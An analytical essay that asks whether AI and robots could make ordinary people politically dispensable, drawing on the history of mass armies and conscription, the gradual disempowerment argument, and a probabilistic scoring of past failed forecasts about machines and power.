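Gartzke (2019) argues in *Blood and robots* that destroying a robot puts less pressure on a government than killing a soldier, because war exerts that pressure partly through deaths. A government that loses only machines can replace them and keep fighting. An opponent who cannot beat the machines therefore has reason to avoid battle, prolong the war and attack people elsewhere, first leaders and supply staff and eventually civilians. The argument is theoretical, since nobody has yet fought a war without human combatants, but Gartzke gives examples of casualties putting pressure on governments. In Somalia in 1993, the deaths of 18 American soldiers persuaded President Bill Clinton to withdraw.

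Inside a country, this would be an ugly form of leverage. Protesters facing robot police would have no soldiers to win over, and the most violent among them might attack officials, engineers or passers-by instead. The attacks would hurt the ruler but also give him an excuse for repression. Most of the population would have no say in what the attackers demanded and might suffer from both sides.

Gartzke does not expect countermeasures to cancel the ruler's advantage. He thinks machines that can patrol a foreign country cheaply would also make repression at home cheaper, and that elites might then need the public's loyalty less. In his view, most people may lose political influence even though the weaker side can still hurt the stronger one.

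### Whether AI ends the cycle

A countermeasure helps only until the other side cancels it. If the weaker side takes x days to find a new one and the stronger side takes y days to cancel it, the weaker side has a working countermeasure for this share of the time:

y / (x + y)

Suppose the weaker side takes 30 days to find a countermeasure and the ruler takes 90 days to cancel it. The weaker side then has a working countermeasure 75 per cent of the time. If AI lets the ruler cancel each one in two days, the share falls to about 6 per cent. If the weaker side also uses AI and finds a new one every day, the share rises to 67 per cent. So the outcome depends mostly on which side AI speeds up more.

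There is good evidence that AI can speed up software repair. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. AI has improved since then. A general system might also be harder to fool than Igloo White, because it could compare a truck's noise with photographs, fuel deliveries and intercepted calls. AI will shorten repair times much less where the work requires new equipment, such as hanging nets or rebuilding a factory, at least until robots can make and install that equipment.

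Copied machines share their flaws, so someone who finds a flaw in one police robot may be able to stop every copy. That makes k enormous until the ruler sends out a repair, which can reach all the machines at once.

A ruler's opponents may have capable AI too. Edwards and Emberson estimated for Epoch AI in May 2026 that open-weight models are about four months behind the leading ones. The length of tasks AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, so an open-weight model could handle tasks a little under half as long as the best closed model can. That disadvantage is real but hardly decisive. A ruler with access to unreleased models would have a longer lead, and he could also try to stop people from downloading new open-weight models.

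Hardware may matter more than the lag. If finding a weakness takes 10,000 hours of a model's running time, a group that can run 20 copies needs 500 hours, or about three weeks. A ruler who runs 10,000 copies needs one hour, and could repair the weakness long before the group found it. He must search every system he relies on, while the group needs only one flaw. But searching on a large scale takes so much compute that whoever owns the data centres still has an advantage, however good the free models are.

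#### Finding the organisers first

A ruler could also break the cycle by arresting people before they have a countermeasure. Developing one takes meetings, purchases and failed trials, all of which leave traces. If each member of a ten-person group has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered in a given month, and one discovery exposes them all, the group has a 60 per cent chance of lasting the month. If better surveillance raises each member's risk to 20 per cent, the group's chance falls to 11 per cent. North Vietnam could experiment for years because it had its own territory and powerful allies. A domestic opposition without a foreign refuge would have to experiment within reach of the ruler's surveillance.

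AI could help the group by doing some of its members' work. A group of three people who each face the 20 per cent risk has a 51 per cent chance of lasting the month. Surveillance therefore gives opponents a reason to work in very small groups, and AI makes such groups more capable.

A countermeasure that needs only a few experts would restore leverage to those experts, but not to the rest of the population. North Vietnam's leaders could not have resisted the Americans without the tens of thousands of drivers, porters and road builders who kept the Ho Chi Minh Trail open. Three experts who could disable a ruler's robots would not need help on that scale.

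## War between states and the need to mobilise the population

North Vietnam's rulers needed all those drivers and porters because they were fighting another state. A ruler with only his own subjects to fear may manage with a few loyal guards. But if a neighbour might invade with a million men, the ruler needs a comparable force, which until now has consisted mostly of people. Historians use the term mobilisation for drawing the population into a war effort as soldiers, workers and taxpayers.

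### The bargain

Suppose two hostile neighbours have 20 million people each and armies of 400,000, or 2 per cent. One of them raises its army to 2 million. The other has to match it, find an ally or risk defeat. To get 1.6 million more men, its government must call up farmers, shopkeepers and skilled workers, whose absence does more damage to the economy than that of the poor men it used to recruit. It also needs people to make the rifles and money to pay for them. It can't get all of this by force, because men hide, workers strike and taxpayers conceal their income. So it offers something in return, such as the vote, pensions for widows or a heavy tax on firms that profit from the war. If it offers too little, it fields a smaller or less willing army and may lose.

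Charles Tilly described the first part of this process in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers wanted men and money for war, their subjects resisted, and the rulers bargained with those they could not crush. Much of the modern state, including parliaments with power over taxes, grew out of these bargains.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski made a more general claim in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He called the share of the population that a state uses for war its military participation ratio. He argued that inequality tends to shrink when this ratio is high, because rulers depend on many people, and tends to grow when a few specialists do the fighting.

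In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised heavily for the First World War raised their top rates of income tax much further than countries that stayed out. The top American rate went from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think these increases came mainly from the argument that if the state conscripted poor men to fight, it was only fair to tax the rich more heavily. In their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016), they found that extending the vote had not been enough by itself to produce such taxes.

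Britain fits the pattern well. About four in ten British men had no vote in 1914, and the government introduced conscription in 1916. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to most women over 30. But the Netherlands and Sweden adopted universal suffrage at about the same time without fighting in the war, so war was not the only cause. The Soviet Union mobilised some 34 million people in the Second World War without giving them any say in how Stalin governed. A ruler can raise an army with fewer political concessions if people are frightened enough of him, or more frightened of the enemy.

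### Railways and the mass army

If rivalry always forced rulers to mobilise their people, armies should have been huge in the seventeenth century, when the great powers were at war in 65 per cent of the years for which they count as great powers. The figure for the twentieth century is 23 per cent. Yet the armies of the seventeenth century were small, as Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, showed with data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. The working paper became a journal article in 2014. Its averages for years of war are:

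| Century | Average size of armed forces | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2.76 million | 3.4% |

The three researchers attribute the change mainly to transport. Before railways, armies took much of their food from the land they crossed, so the harvest limited their size. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Railways could supply millions of men in one place with food and ammunition, and the telegraph let generals command them.

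To test this, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage used 443 observations, each covering one great power in one year of war. They compared each country's mobilisation before and after three dates. After 1859, when France used railways on a large scale in its Italian campaign, armies were on average 2 million men larger, and the share of the population in uniform rose by 2.1 percentage points. After 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became accurate enough to be useful, the share fell by 2 percentage points. They detected no change after 1789, the year of the French Revolution.

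The last result is surprising, because many historians and political scientists date the mass army to the French Revolution's "nation in arms". France raised 732,000 soldiers in 1794, twice its previous peak, in 1747. But that was only 2.7 per cent of the population, and by 1797 the share had fallen to 1.4 per cent, which was normal for the eighteenth century. Napoleon let rich men pay substitutes to serve for them. In 1918 the French army was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's had been in 1812, and more than 15 per cent of the population was serving.

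Nationalism may still have mattered once railways had been built. The researchers used literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, because schools teach children which nation they belong to, and found that higher literacy was associated with larger armies mainly in countries with extensive railways. Universal conscription that the rich could not buy their way out of also came late almost everywhere: 1868 in Austria, 1874 in Russia and 1905 in France. The main exception was Prussia, which introduced it in 1813.

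#### How firm these results are

Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after allowing for population, income and other differences. This could overstate the effect of railways, because a government planning a war might both lay track and raise an army. But Onorato and colleagues cite research showing that governments expecting war often nationalised their railways but seldom laid more track. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which did not depend on trains to reach a battle. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent and the army by 1,231 per cent.

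The evidence about missiles is much weaker. When the researchers leave out both world wars, the link between missiles and smaller forces disappears, while the link with railways mostly survives. Few wars between 1970 and 2000 involved great powers, and France never faced one that called for a mass army. Missiles may have made mass armies less useful, or the great powers may just not have needed them.

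The mass army lasted little more than a century and peaked in the two world wars. It depended on technology that let governments supply millions of soldiers but gave them no better way to deliver as much force. Rivalry between states protected ordinary people when the most effective army a state could field was also a very large one, but it does not always protect them.

### Why the small armies did not replace the large ones

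Fuller, Seeckt and de Gaulle thought in the 1920s and 1930s that this period was already ending. Seeckt had commanded the German army that the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000 men, and he believed that a mass of conscripts was too slow to win a decisive victory. In 1934 de Gaulle proposed a force of 100,000 professionals in six armoured divisions. Seeckt and de Gaulle would both have kept some mass military service, with professionals attacking and less thoroughly trained men holding the ground behind them.

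They were largely right about how to break through. In May 1940 Germany's ten armoured divisions led the attack that defeated France in six weeks, although France had mobilised about 5 million men. But these divisions were a small part of the German army. More than 120 other divisions, most of them infantry on foot with horse-drawn supplies, had to follow, close the gaps and hold the ground the tanks had taken.

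The rest of the forecast failed in the Soviet Union. Germany invaded in June 1941 with about 3 million soldiers, 3,500 tanks and more than 600,000 horses. The tanks surrounded whole armies, but the country was too large for them to end the war before winter, and by the end of the year the Germans had lost more than 800,000 men killed, wounded or missing. At that rate, a professional force of 100,000 would have been gone within weeks. The Soviet Union lost even more men, but it replaced them with conscripts and built new tanks in factories staffed increasingly by women and teenagers.

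The forecasters had pictured a short war in which only one side had learned to use tanks. Once both sides had them, tanks used up people faster. Lorries also extended what railways had done for armies by carrying supplies beyond the end of the line. The largest force in Onorato and colleagues' data, 12.5 million people, dates from the twentieth century, long after the first tanks.

### What happened when armies shrank

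The forecast came true later, for somewhat different reasons. Nuclear weapons made a long war between great powers less likely, and accurate missiles threatened large formations. By the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army west across Europe. Rising wages also made soldiers more expensive. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973. France's last conscripts went home in 2001, 67 years after de Gaulle's proposal.

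Neither democracy nor welfare then declined, at least for several decades, though both should have if military service had been their main support. Spain, Portugal and much of eastern Europe became democracies after 1970, and public social spending in the rich countries of the OECD rose from around 15 per cent of national income in 1980 to over 20 per cent in the early 2020s. Taxes on the rich did fall, as Scheve and Stasavage's argument would predict, though governments had other reasons for cutting them. The top American rate of income tax went from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988.

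This is somewhat reassuring, but it tests only one of the four dependences. The governments that stopped needing mass armies still needed people to work, pay taxes and staff their offices, and those people could still vote. Once pensions and health services existed, they also had millions of beneficiaries ready to defend them.

### When a government still recruits people

A government that wants the most military force for its money recruits another person as long as

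v / (c + g) > u / m

Here v is the military value one more person adds in a year, c is the cost of paying, training and equipping that person, and g is the cost of the concessions that persuade people to serve. The value one more machine adds is u, and its yearly cost is m.

Suppose a soldier adds 100 units of value, costs €60,000 a year and requires concessions worth another €20,000. The government gets 1.25 units per €1,000. A machine that adds 40 units and costs €40,000 a year gives 1 unit per €1,000, so the government recruits the soldier. If the machine improves to 60 units, it gives 1.5 units per €1,000, and the government buys it instead. But a dictator who can conscript soldiers without making concessions gets 1.67 units per €1,000 from each one, so he keeps conscripting. Concessions therefore make soldiers easier to replace, and those who had won the largest concessions would be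 replaced first.

Three things complicate the comparison. A machine that needs a crew raises the value of the people who can operate it, so v may rise along with u. If factories cannot make enough machines, a government at war will use people too, even if they are less effective for their cost. And c includes what a conscript would have produced as a civilian, which AI could reduce by taking over civilian jobs. Conscripting people who have no other work takes little away from production, so some might remain useful to the army for a while after employers stopped needing them.

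#### Ukraine and Russia

Drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, yet both the Russian and Ukrainian governments have worked hard to find more men. Ukraine lowered the minimum age for compulsory mobilisation from 27 to 25 in April 2024. In February 2025 it began offering volunteers aged 18 to 24 a million hryvnias, about $24,000, for a year's service. The same money would have bought around 40 small attack drones at $600 each. The offer suggests the government valued one young soldier at least as highly as 40 more drones, which would also have needed crews.

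Russia has relied more on paying recruits. By 2025 a recruit who signed up in Moscow could earn 5.2 million roubles in his first year, about four times the average Russian wage. The government also changed the law so that draft boards could work all year from January 2026, instead of only in spring and autumn.

Both Russia and Ukraine still needed ordinary people to fight, but those people got very different things in return. Russia has given its recruits money but no political rights. It raised its top rate of income tax from 15 to 22 per cent in 2025, a modest case of wartime taxes on the rich, and then raised value-added tax, which everyone pays. In Ukraine, crowds protested in July 2025 against a law that weakened two anti-corruption agencies, and parliament reversed it within ten days. The government had reason to listen to the young protesters because it needed them as soldiers. It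 also needed money from the European Union, which had objected to the law too, so the reversal was not due to the protests alone.

#### Conscription in Europe

The war has also led other European governments to seek more soldiers. Denmark extended conscription to women in July 2025, and Croatia reintroduced compulsory military service, lasting two months, in 2026. Germany, which suspended conscription in 2011, passed a new military service law in December 2025. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Wehrdienstes* (Bundesregierung, 2025), justified the law by the danger from Russia, which matches the first step of the bargain almost word for word.

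Military service in Germany remains voluntary. Young people receive a questionnaire when they turn 18. Men must answer it and may have to pay up to €250 if they don't, according to n-tv's *Bundeswehr-Fragebogen* (2026). From summer 2027, every 18-year-old man will also have to attend a medical examination. Parliament would have to pass another law to order conscription. Volunteers get €2,600 a month before tax, and those who stay for a year can get help paying for a driving licence, tünews reports.

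So far the money has attracted enough recruits. At the end of October 2026 Germany had 190,600 soldiers, 6,400 more than a year earlier and slightly above the legal target for the year (Wacket, 2026, *Bundeswehr übertrifft Personalziel für 2026 bereits im Oktober*). Applications had risen by 31 per cent, and Defence Minister Boris Pistorius said that if this continued, conscription would not be needed. The target for 2035 is 255,000 to 270,000 (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Bundeswehr-Truppenstärke über Plan*). At 6,400 a year Germany would have about 248,000 by then, so recruitment has to speed up a little.

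Some young people in Germany are preparing for military service to become less voluntary. Germans filed 16,869 applications for conscientious objection in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,879 in all of 2025, according to UA.News' *Germany received 16,869 conscientious objection applications in 10 months* (2026).

These numbers are very small compared with a mass army. Germany's 190,600 soldiers are about 0.23 per cent of its population, and the 460,000 soldiers and reservists it wants by the early 2030s would be about 0.55 per cent. The great powers of the eighteenth century used three times that share, though in wartime. Few Germans could gain much leverage by serving in so small a force. The recruitment drive shows that a rich government with access to drones still considers soldiers worth paying for in 2026. It is weaker evidence of how useful soldiers are, since planners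 can be slow to notice a change, as with the several armies that still had horse cavalry in 1939.

### The reversal

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, thinks the same rivalry could work against people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025, he argued that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, above all for economic growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. If machines fight and produce better than people, a state that keeps relying on people falls behind its rivals.

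This could happen without any ruler disliking his subjects, as in Kulveit and colleagues' wider argument about competition. In 1916, a government that refused to conscript people, or to give them anything in return, risked losing the war. With good enough machines, governments would no longer need the soldiers and taxes they once gained by providing schools, pensions and freedoms, so these would become a net cost. Governments that cut them could buy more machines, and the others would have to do the same.

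Suppose two rival states each produce 100 units a year and no longer need their people to fight or work. The first spends 30 units on its people and has 70 left for machines. The second spends 5 and has 95 left, so it can buy 36 per cent more machines every year. If the two go to war, the first is likely to lose, however much its leaders care about their citizens.

Duvenaud adds that people living on a state income would have time to campaign for a larger one and few other ways to get ahead. He expects a government that tolerated this to be under constant pressure, and one that suppressed it to compete better. A state that needs people at work must also let them move about and manage their own affairs, and it would lose this reason for allowing freedom if it no longer needed their work.

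His historical evidence is weaker than his reasoning. Onorato and colleagues' results suggest that the great powers needed very large armies for only about one of the two or three centuries he has in mind, so his case has to rest mostly on the economy. Democracy also spread after the era of mass armies, which suggests that rights can last after one of the needs that helped create them has gone.

#### The reply from abundance

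The strongest reply to the reversal is that if machines were productive enough to replace people, supporting those people would take only a small share of output. Suppose output in both states grows tenfold, to 1,000 units, while each goes on spending the same amount on its people. The first state then has 970 units left for machines and the second has 995. The second state's advantage has shrunk from 36 per cent to less than 3 per cent, which an alliance or a better general could easily offset.

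States can also survive without being as strong as possible. Costa Rica has done so since abolishing its army in 1948. Few states have disappeared by conquest since 1945, and a country with nuclear weapons that an enemy cannot destroy does not need to match that enemy's robot forces, unless AI makes it possible to counter those weapons. The pressure to cut every unnecessary cost may therefore be much weaker than in the example of the two states.

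This reply works only if people's incomes grow more slowly than the economy. If they still demand 30 per cent of 1,000 units, the first state has 700 left and the gap returns to 36 per cent. A small advantage can also grow if the second state invests it every year. Duvenaud accepts that people might live well for a long time while the machine economy grew, and he does not think they will inevitably lose their income. He expects the danger later, when land or energy becomes scarce and feeding people takes resources that machines could use.

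The reply seems right that competition would not force governments to abandon their people, at least during that long interval, but competition would not force governments to look after them either. The British soldiers of 1918 could expect their government to need them again, as it did in 1939. People defended by machines would have to rely instead on their votes or their rulers' goodwill.

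## What a record of failed forecasts can prove

The professional army de Gaulle proposed arrived so late that a scorer could call his forecast wrong, early or partly right. How much the old forecasts count against the new one about AI depends on judgment calls like this.

### The score

| Forecast | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Cause of the miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller, Seeckt and de Gaulle, 1920s–30s | Small tank forces would beat mass armies | None | Mass armies peaked in 1939–45, then shrank from the 1960s | Both sides had tanks, which used up soldiers faster | Early |
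| Orwell, 1945 | The atomic bomb might end the power to revolt | None | Two superpowers dominated, but revolts went on succeeding | The bomb is little use against rebels | Partly right |
| Friedrich and Brzezinski, 1956 | Revolt against a totalitarian state would have almost no chance | None | Soviet tanks crushed Hungary's revolt in 1956, but Europe's communist governments fell in 1989–91 | Rulers still needed soldiers and officials | Partly right |
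| Ad Hoc Committee, 1964 | Machines would make most workers unnecessary | None | The number of Americans in work more than doubled | New tasks for people | Wrong |
| Quigley, 1972 | Specialists' weapons would bring back minority rule | None | Armies became specialised while democracy spread | Governments still needed workers and taxpayers | Wrong about government |
| Smith, 2013–14 | Autonomous drones would free their owners from the majority | About 2034 for autonomy | Drones dominate in Ukraine, but people fly them | Drones still need crews | Open |

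Most of these forecasters were largely right about what tanks, bombs or drones could do. They went wrong in inferring that rulers who had these weapons could do without ordinary people. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960, during a war against Algerian rebels, and granted Algeria independence two years later.

Four of the six set no deadline and made no claim precise enough to fail on a particular day, and Quigley's is hardly better. Two more forecasts, which bring the record to eight, are easier to score. Westmoreland's automated battlefield missed its ten-year deadline in 1979. In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2 per cent of the world's labour force would be needed to produce all the goods people wanted. When that deadline passed in 2025, farming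 alone still employed roughly a quarter of the world's workers.

On a generous reading, the decline of strikes partly supports the Ad Hoc Committee's forecast. In the United States, strikes by at least 1,000 workers fell from 470 in 1952 to 5 in 2009, though there were 33 in 2023. Workers had clearly lost some leverage. But labour law and foreign competition had much to do with it. The committee had also expected people to lose their jobs, but most kept them and stopped striking.

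### Cases that nobody forecast

The record leaves out people whom the powerful did stop needing, because no famous forecast was about them. Until the 1740s, chiefs in the Scottish Highlands valued tenants partly as fighting men. After the Jacobite defeat at Culloden in 1746, Parliament abolished the system of holding land in return for military service. The chiefs became ordinary landlords and soon found they could make more money from sheep than from tenants. The Sutherland estate alone evicted several thousand people between 1807 and 1821. Oil-rich Equatorial Guinea is a more recent example.

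Machines also did this to some groups. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) describes how factories wiped out Britain's handloom weavers and frame knitters within about a generation after 1815. None of these cases involves the whole population of a large country, but they show that what the forecasters feared can happen on a smaller scale, which a tally of forecasts would miss.

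The list is biased in another way, because anyone who collects forecasts to explain why they failed will tend to collect failures. Nobody has drawn a random sample of what writers since 1900 predicted about machines and power, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

### What counting yields

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect next when all one has is a count. After n trials with h hits, the chance that the next trial is a hit is

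(h + 1) / (n + 2)

He derived this by assuming that the unknown chance of a hit was at first equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. He then weighted each value by how well it fitted the record and took the average. Eight misses and no hits give an estimated chance of 10 per cent. If a scorer counts the end of mass conscription and the decline of strikes as hits, the record becomes two hits in eight and the estimate rises to 30 per cent.

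So two debatable scores triple the answer. Leaving out Smith's forecast, whose deadline is eight years away, gives 1/9, or 11 per cent. The starting point also matters. With no record at all, the formula gives 50 per cent, which is generous for such a drastic claim. Someone who started at 5 per cent, as if she had already seen one hit and nineteen misses, would be at 1/28, or just under 4 per cent, after the eight misses.

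The best-known use of the rule is Laplace's own. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, an English translation of his early nineteenth-century work, Laplace (1902) took history to be 5,000 years old and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds were incomparably greater for someone who understood what governs days and seasons, and so didn't have to rely on a count of past sunrises.

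He also described a case in which counting is useless. If a coin has landed heads more often than tails, something in the coin probably favours heads. But if the players change the coin before every throw, the earlier throws give no evidence about the next. The tank, the bomb, the computer and the drone are at least partly like different coins, so a failed forecast about one is limited evidence about the next.

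#### Eight forecasts or three

The rule treats each trial as independent evidence, like a coin throw, but these eight forecasts are not independent. Orwell and Quigley both argued from the cost of weapons. Fuller, Westmoreland and Smith all expected machines to replace infantry, and the Ad Hoc Committee and Rifkin's union leader had much the same idea thirty years apart. If several forecasts share one mistake, counting each forecast counts that mistake several times.

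Grouping the eight forecasts by idea leaves three misses: new weapons make the majority harmless, machines make workers unnecessary, and control of arms and communications makes revolt impossible. Laplace's rule then gives 20 per cent. If we instead keep the eight but count Fuller, Seeckt and de Gaulle separately, there are ten misses and the rule gives 8 per cent. The history gives no basis for choosing between these counts.

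### The choice of reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases with which one compares a new case. A fifty-year-old man who smokes and cycles to work belongs to the classes of fifty-year-old men, smokers and cyclists, and people in each class have a different chance of living to eighty. If statisticians narrow the class to people like him in every respect, he is its only member.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this difficulty affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide decisions. Many philosophers had thought it affected only accounts that define probability as a frequency. Hájek proposed treating probability as always conditional. The man has one chance of reaching eighty given that he smokes and another given that he cycles, but no unconditional chance. Hájek conceded that this doesn't settle which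 figure the man should act on.

The forecast about AI has the same problem. It belongs to the class of forecasts that a machine would make people politically dispensable, which gives it about a 10 per cent chance of being right, but it also belongs to at least two other classes.

#### Two and a half centuries of anxiety about machines

One is the much longer series of warnings that machines would leave people without work. Thomas Mortimer wrote in 1772 that he hoped never to see sawmills that would exclude the labour of thousands. In 1821 David Ricardo announced that he had changed his mind about machinery and now thought it could "render the population redundant". Ewan Clague, later the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics, expected in 1935 that machines would keep displacing workers faster than industry could reabsorb them. Adding these three to the eight gives eleven failed forecasts, and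 the estimate from Laplace's rule falls to 1/13, again about 8 per cent.

Mokyr and colleagues call such predictions wrong by and large, and Ricardo's terribly wrong. That is a little harsh on Ricardo, since by their own account he thought the harmful case was narrow and expected demand for labour to recover in the long run. Improvement was also slow. One estimate they cite is that British real wages rose by less than 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, so a weaver who lost his living in 1820 could have died of old age before the improvement that optimists predicted arrived.

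The three historians and economists' explanation for the failed forecasts matters more here than the number of failures. In their account, early machines could not reason, compare, read or hear. They could replace only a limited range of human activities, and new products and industries kept creating other work. The three admit that if AI and robotics continued on their trend, it was "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different.

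They nevertheless concluded that it probably would not be, because comparative advantage would leave most people with useful tasks. They called the idea of robots with a comparative advantage in everything nonsensical, and they are right by definition. But, as in Restrepo's model, having a comparative advantage in some task does not determine how much that task pays. They accepted that some workers' wages might need topping up from public funds, and a person who lives on such a top-up has little to withhold from the government that pays it.

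#### The horse

The other class has a much less comforting record. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared people to horses, whose role in production tractors first reduced and then eliminated. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee took up the comparison in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to 21 million, while railways expanded, but had fallen to 3 million by 1960.

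Railways had increased the demand for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from the station. A forecaster in 1900 could have listed the canal boat, the steam engine, the railway and the electric tram as machines that had failed to make the horse unnecessary, and concluded that the motor car would fail too. The list would have been accurate, but the conclusion would have been wrong because the earlier machines had all left work for horses, and the lorry and the tractor did not.

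Comparative advantage did not protect horses. A horse in 1940 could still pull a cart, but on most farms the work was no longer worth the feed. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* applies the point to people. It argues that machines used to replace human strength and dexterity and are now beginning to replace mental work, which leaves people with work that depends on personal warmth and mental work that has not yet been computerised.

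The horse, however, is a weak reference class. It is a single case, and everyone who uses it chose it knowing how it ended. Laplace's rule applied to one hit in one trial gives 2/3, which nobody should take seriously. Horses also never owned property, voted or organised. Brynjolfsson and McAfee stressed this difference, because people who see themselves losing their economic value can vote for a share of the proceeds, or revolt. But the political forecast about AI is that voting and revolt would lose their force too, so relying on them assumes the point in dispute. The horse example shows only that a long run of failed forecasts can end abruptly.

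### The dispute over the outside view

Psychologists still have good evidence that people should consult the record. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on decision-making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After a year he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls that he then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about similar teams. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and he could not think of one that had taken less than seven years. A few minutes earlier Fox had given an optimistic estimate himself, because he had not thought to apply what he knew about other teams to his own. The book took eight more years, and no school ever used it.

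Kahneman called the team's estimate an inside view, based on the details of the case, and Fox's figures an outside view, based on how similar cases had turned out. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes over-optimistic plans to the inside view and to a strong tendency to treat every problem as unique. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later found something similar in politics when he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts, who did worse on average than simple extrapolation. In his later tournaments, the best forecasters tended to start from a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case.

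The method is useful in practice when the reference class is good, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Collins's *The outside view* reports that planners typically overestimate demand for new railways by 51 per cent, according to Bent Flyvbjerg's database of large projects, and that planners have used the database to correct cost estimates for London's Crossrail and Edinburgh's trams. Edinburgh's trams still cost £776 million, about twice the original budget.

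Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks people generalize much too far from this success. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) accepts that a student who finished her last three essays a day before the deadline will probably do so again, because the new essay is much like the old ones. But with self-improving AI, he argues, people choose a reference class that suits them and then declare further argument unnecessary. One blogger had classed it with beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true. The economist Robin Hanson had classed it with farming and industry, each of which greatly sped up growth. Yudkowsky said he could as easily class it with the origin of life. He called this game reference class tennis and preferred to reason about causes, even if that supported only vague predictions.

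Hanson replied under the post that he had never tried to stop the argument and had answered Yudkowsky's reasons at length. He thinks the two approaches lie on a continuum and that it matters how well tested one's concepts are. In his account, an outside view uses features whose value people already know, while an inside view relies on longer chains of inference. His warning about long chains is fair when applied to the case for political dispensability, which requires AI to become general, then cheap, then embodied in robots, and then to stay under a ruler's control.

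*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) objects to the phrase "outside view". Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had heard people use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and rejecting whatever sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and thought that the others gained undeserved scientific credibility from the phrase. He asked people to name their method instead. A critical reviewer replied that the broad distinction between inside and outside views had often improved their own judgement, and that asking speakers what they meant was enough.

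The eight forecasts are an analogy by Kokotajlo's standard, which he describes as a reference class with a smaller sample and looser similarities. Flyvbjerg can draw on many projects whose costs planners estimated in comparable ways, whereas nobody can say whether Orwell's essay and Smith's column belong in the same class. The record is still useful for Kahneman's original purpose, as a check on people who are sure their case is unique, but it gives no basis for choosing between 8 per cent and 20 per cent.

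### One cause or several

The record's relevance to AI depends on why the forecasts failed. If they failed for one shared reason and AI removes it, we can learn little about AI from the record. If they failed for several independent reasons, AI would have to remove all of them for the forecast to come true, and the record remains a serious warning against making it again.

An obvious possible reason for all the failures is that each machine did one kind of thing and left people the rest. The rulers of eastern Europe, for example, had a near-monopoly of weapons in 1989, but they still needed people to fire them. Mokyr and colleagues give the same reason for the failure of the economic forecasts. If this is the whole explanation, the record of failed forecasts is not evidence either way about whether a system that could do nearly everything would make ordinary people politically dispensable.

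Narrowness does not explain two of the causes as easily. The first is that opponents adapt, as North Vietnam's drivers did, and they could adapt to a general system too. The second is the vote. Constitutional law and the habit of obeying election results probably helped democracy survive the end of the mass army, and both can persist however many things an AI system is able to do.

AI's chance of overcoming every obstacle to ruling without people depends on whether the obstacles are independent. Suppose there are four, and AI has a 70 per cent chance of overcoming each. If they are independent, the chance that it overcomes all four is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Laplace warned that an event which depends on a series of very probable steps may be very improbable. But if AI that is general enough would overcome all four obstacles, and AI that isn't would overcome none, the chance is 70 per cent.

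These obstacles are probably partly linked. An AI system good enough to replace tax officials would probably also be good at finding dissidents, so overcoming one obstacle makes overcoming the other more likely. Robots are less closely linked to either, because they depend on motors, batteries and factories as well as software.

### Moving the number with evidence

A low starting figure can rise quickly if the evidence is strong. The rule is easiest to apply in odds:

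new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the forecast is true

A probability of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is six times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false raises those odds to 6 to 9, or 40 per cent. The same evidence moves someone who started at 30 per cent to 72 per cent, and someone who started just below 4 per cent to only 18 per cent. People who agree on every new fact can therefore keep disagreeing for a long time because they scored the old forecasts differently.

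Few findings are six times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. A tax ministry that ran for a year without officials and lost no revenue might be one. The lengthening tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests are much weaker evidence, because we would expect them even if AI mastered programming and rulers still needed electricians and police. If they are only twice as likely when the forecast is true, they raise its probability from 10 per cent to 18. Several measures of progress in programming also can't each count as separate evidence, since they largely record the same thing.

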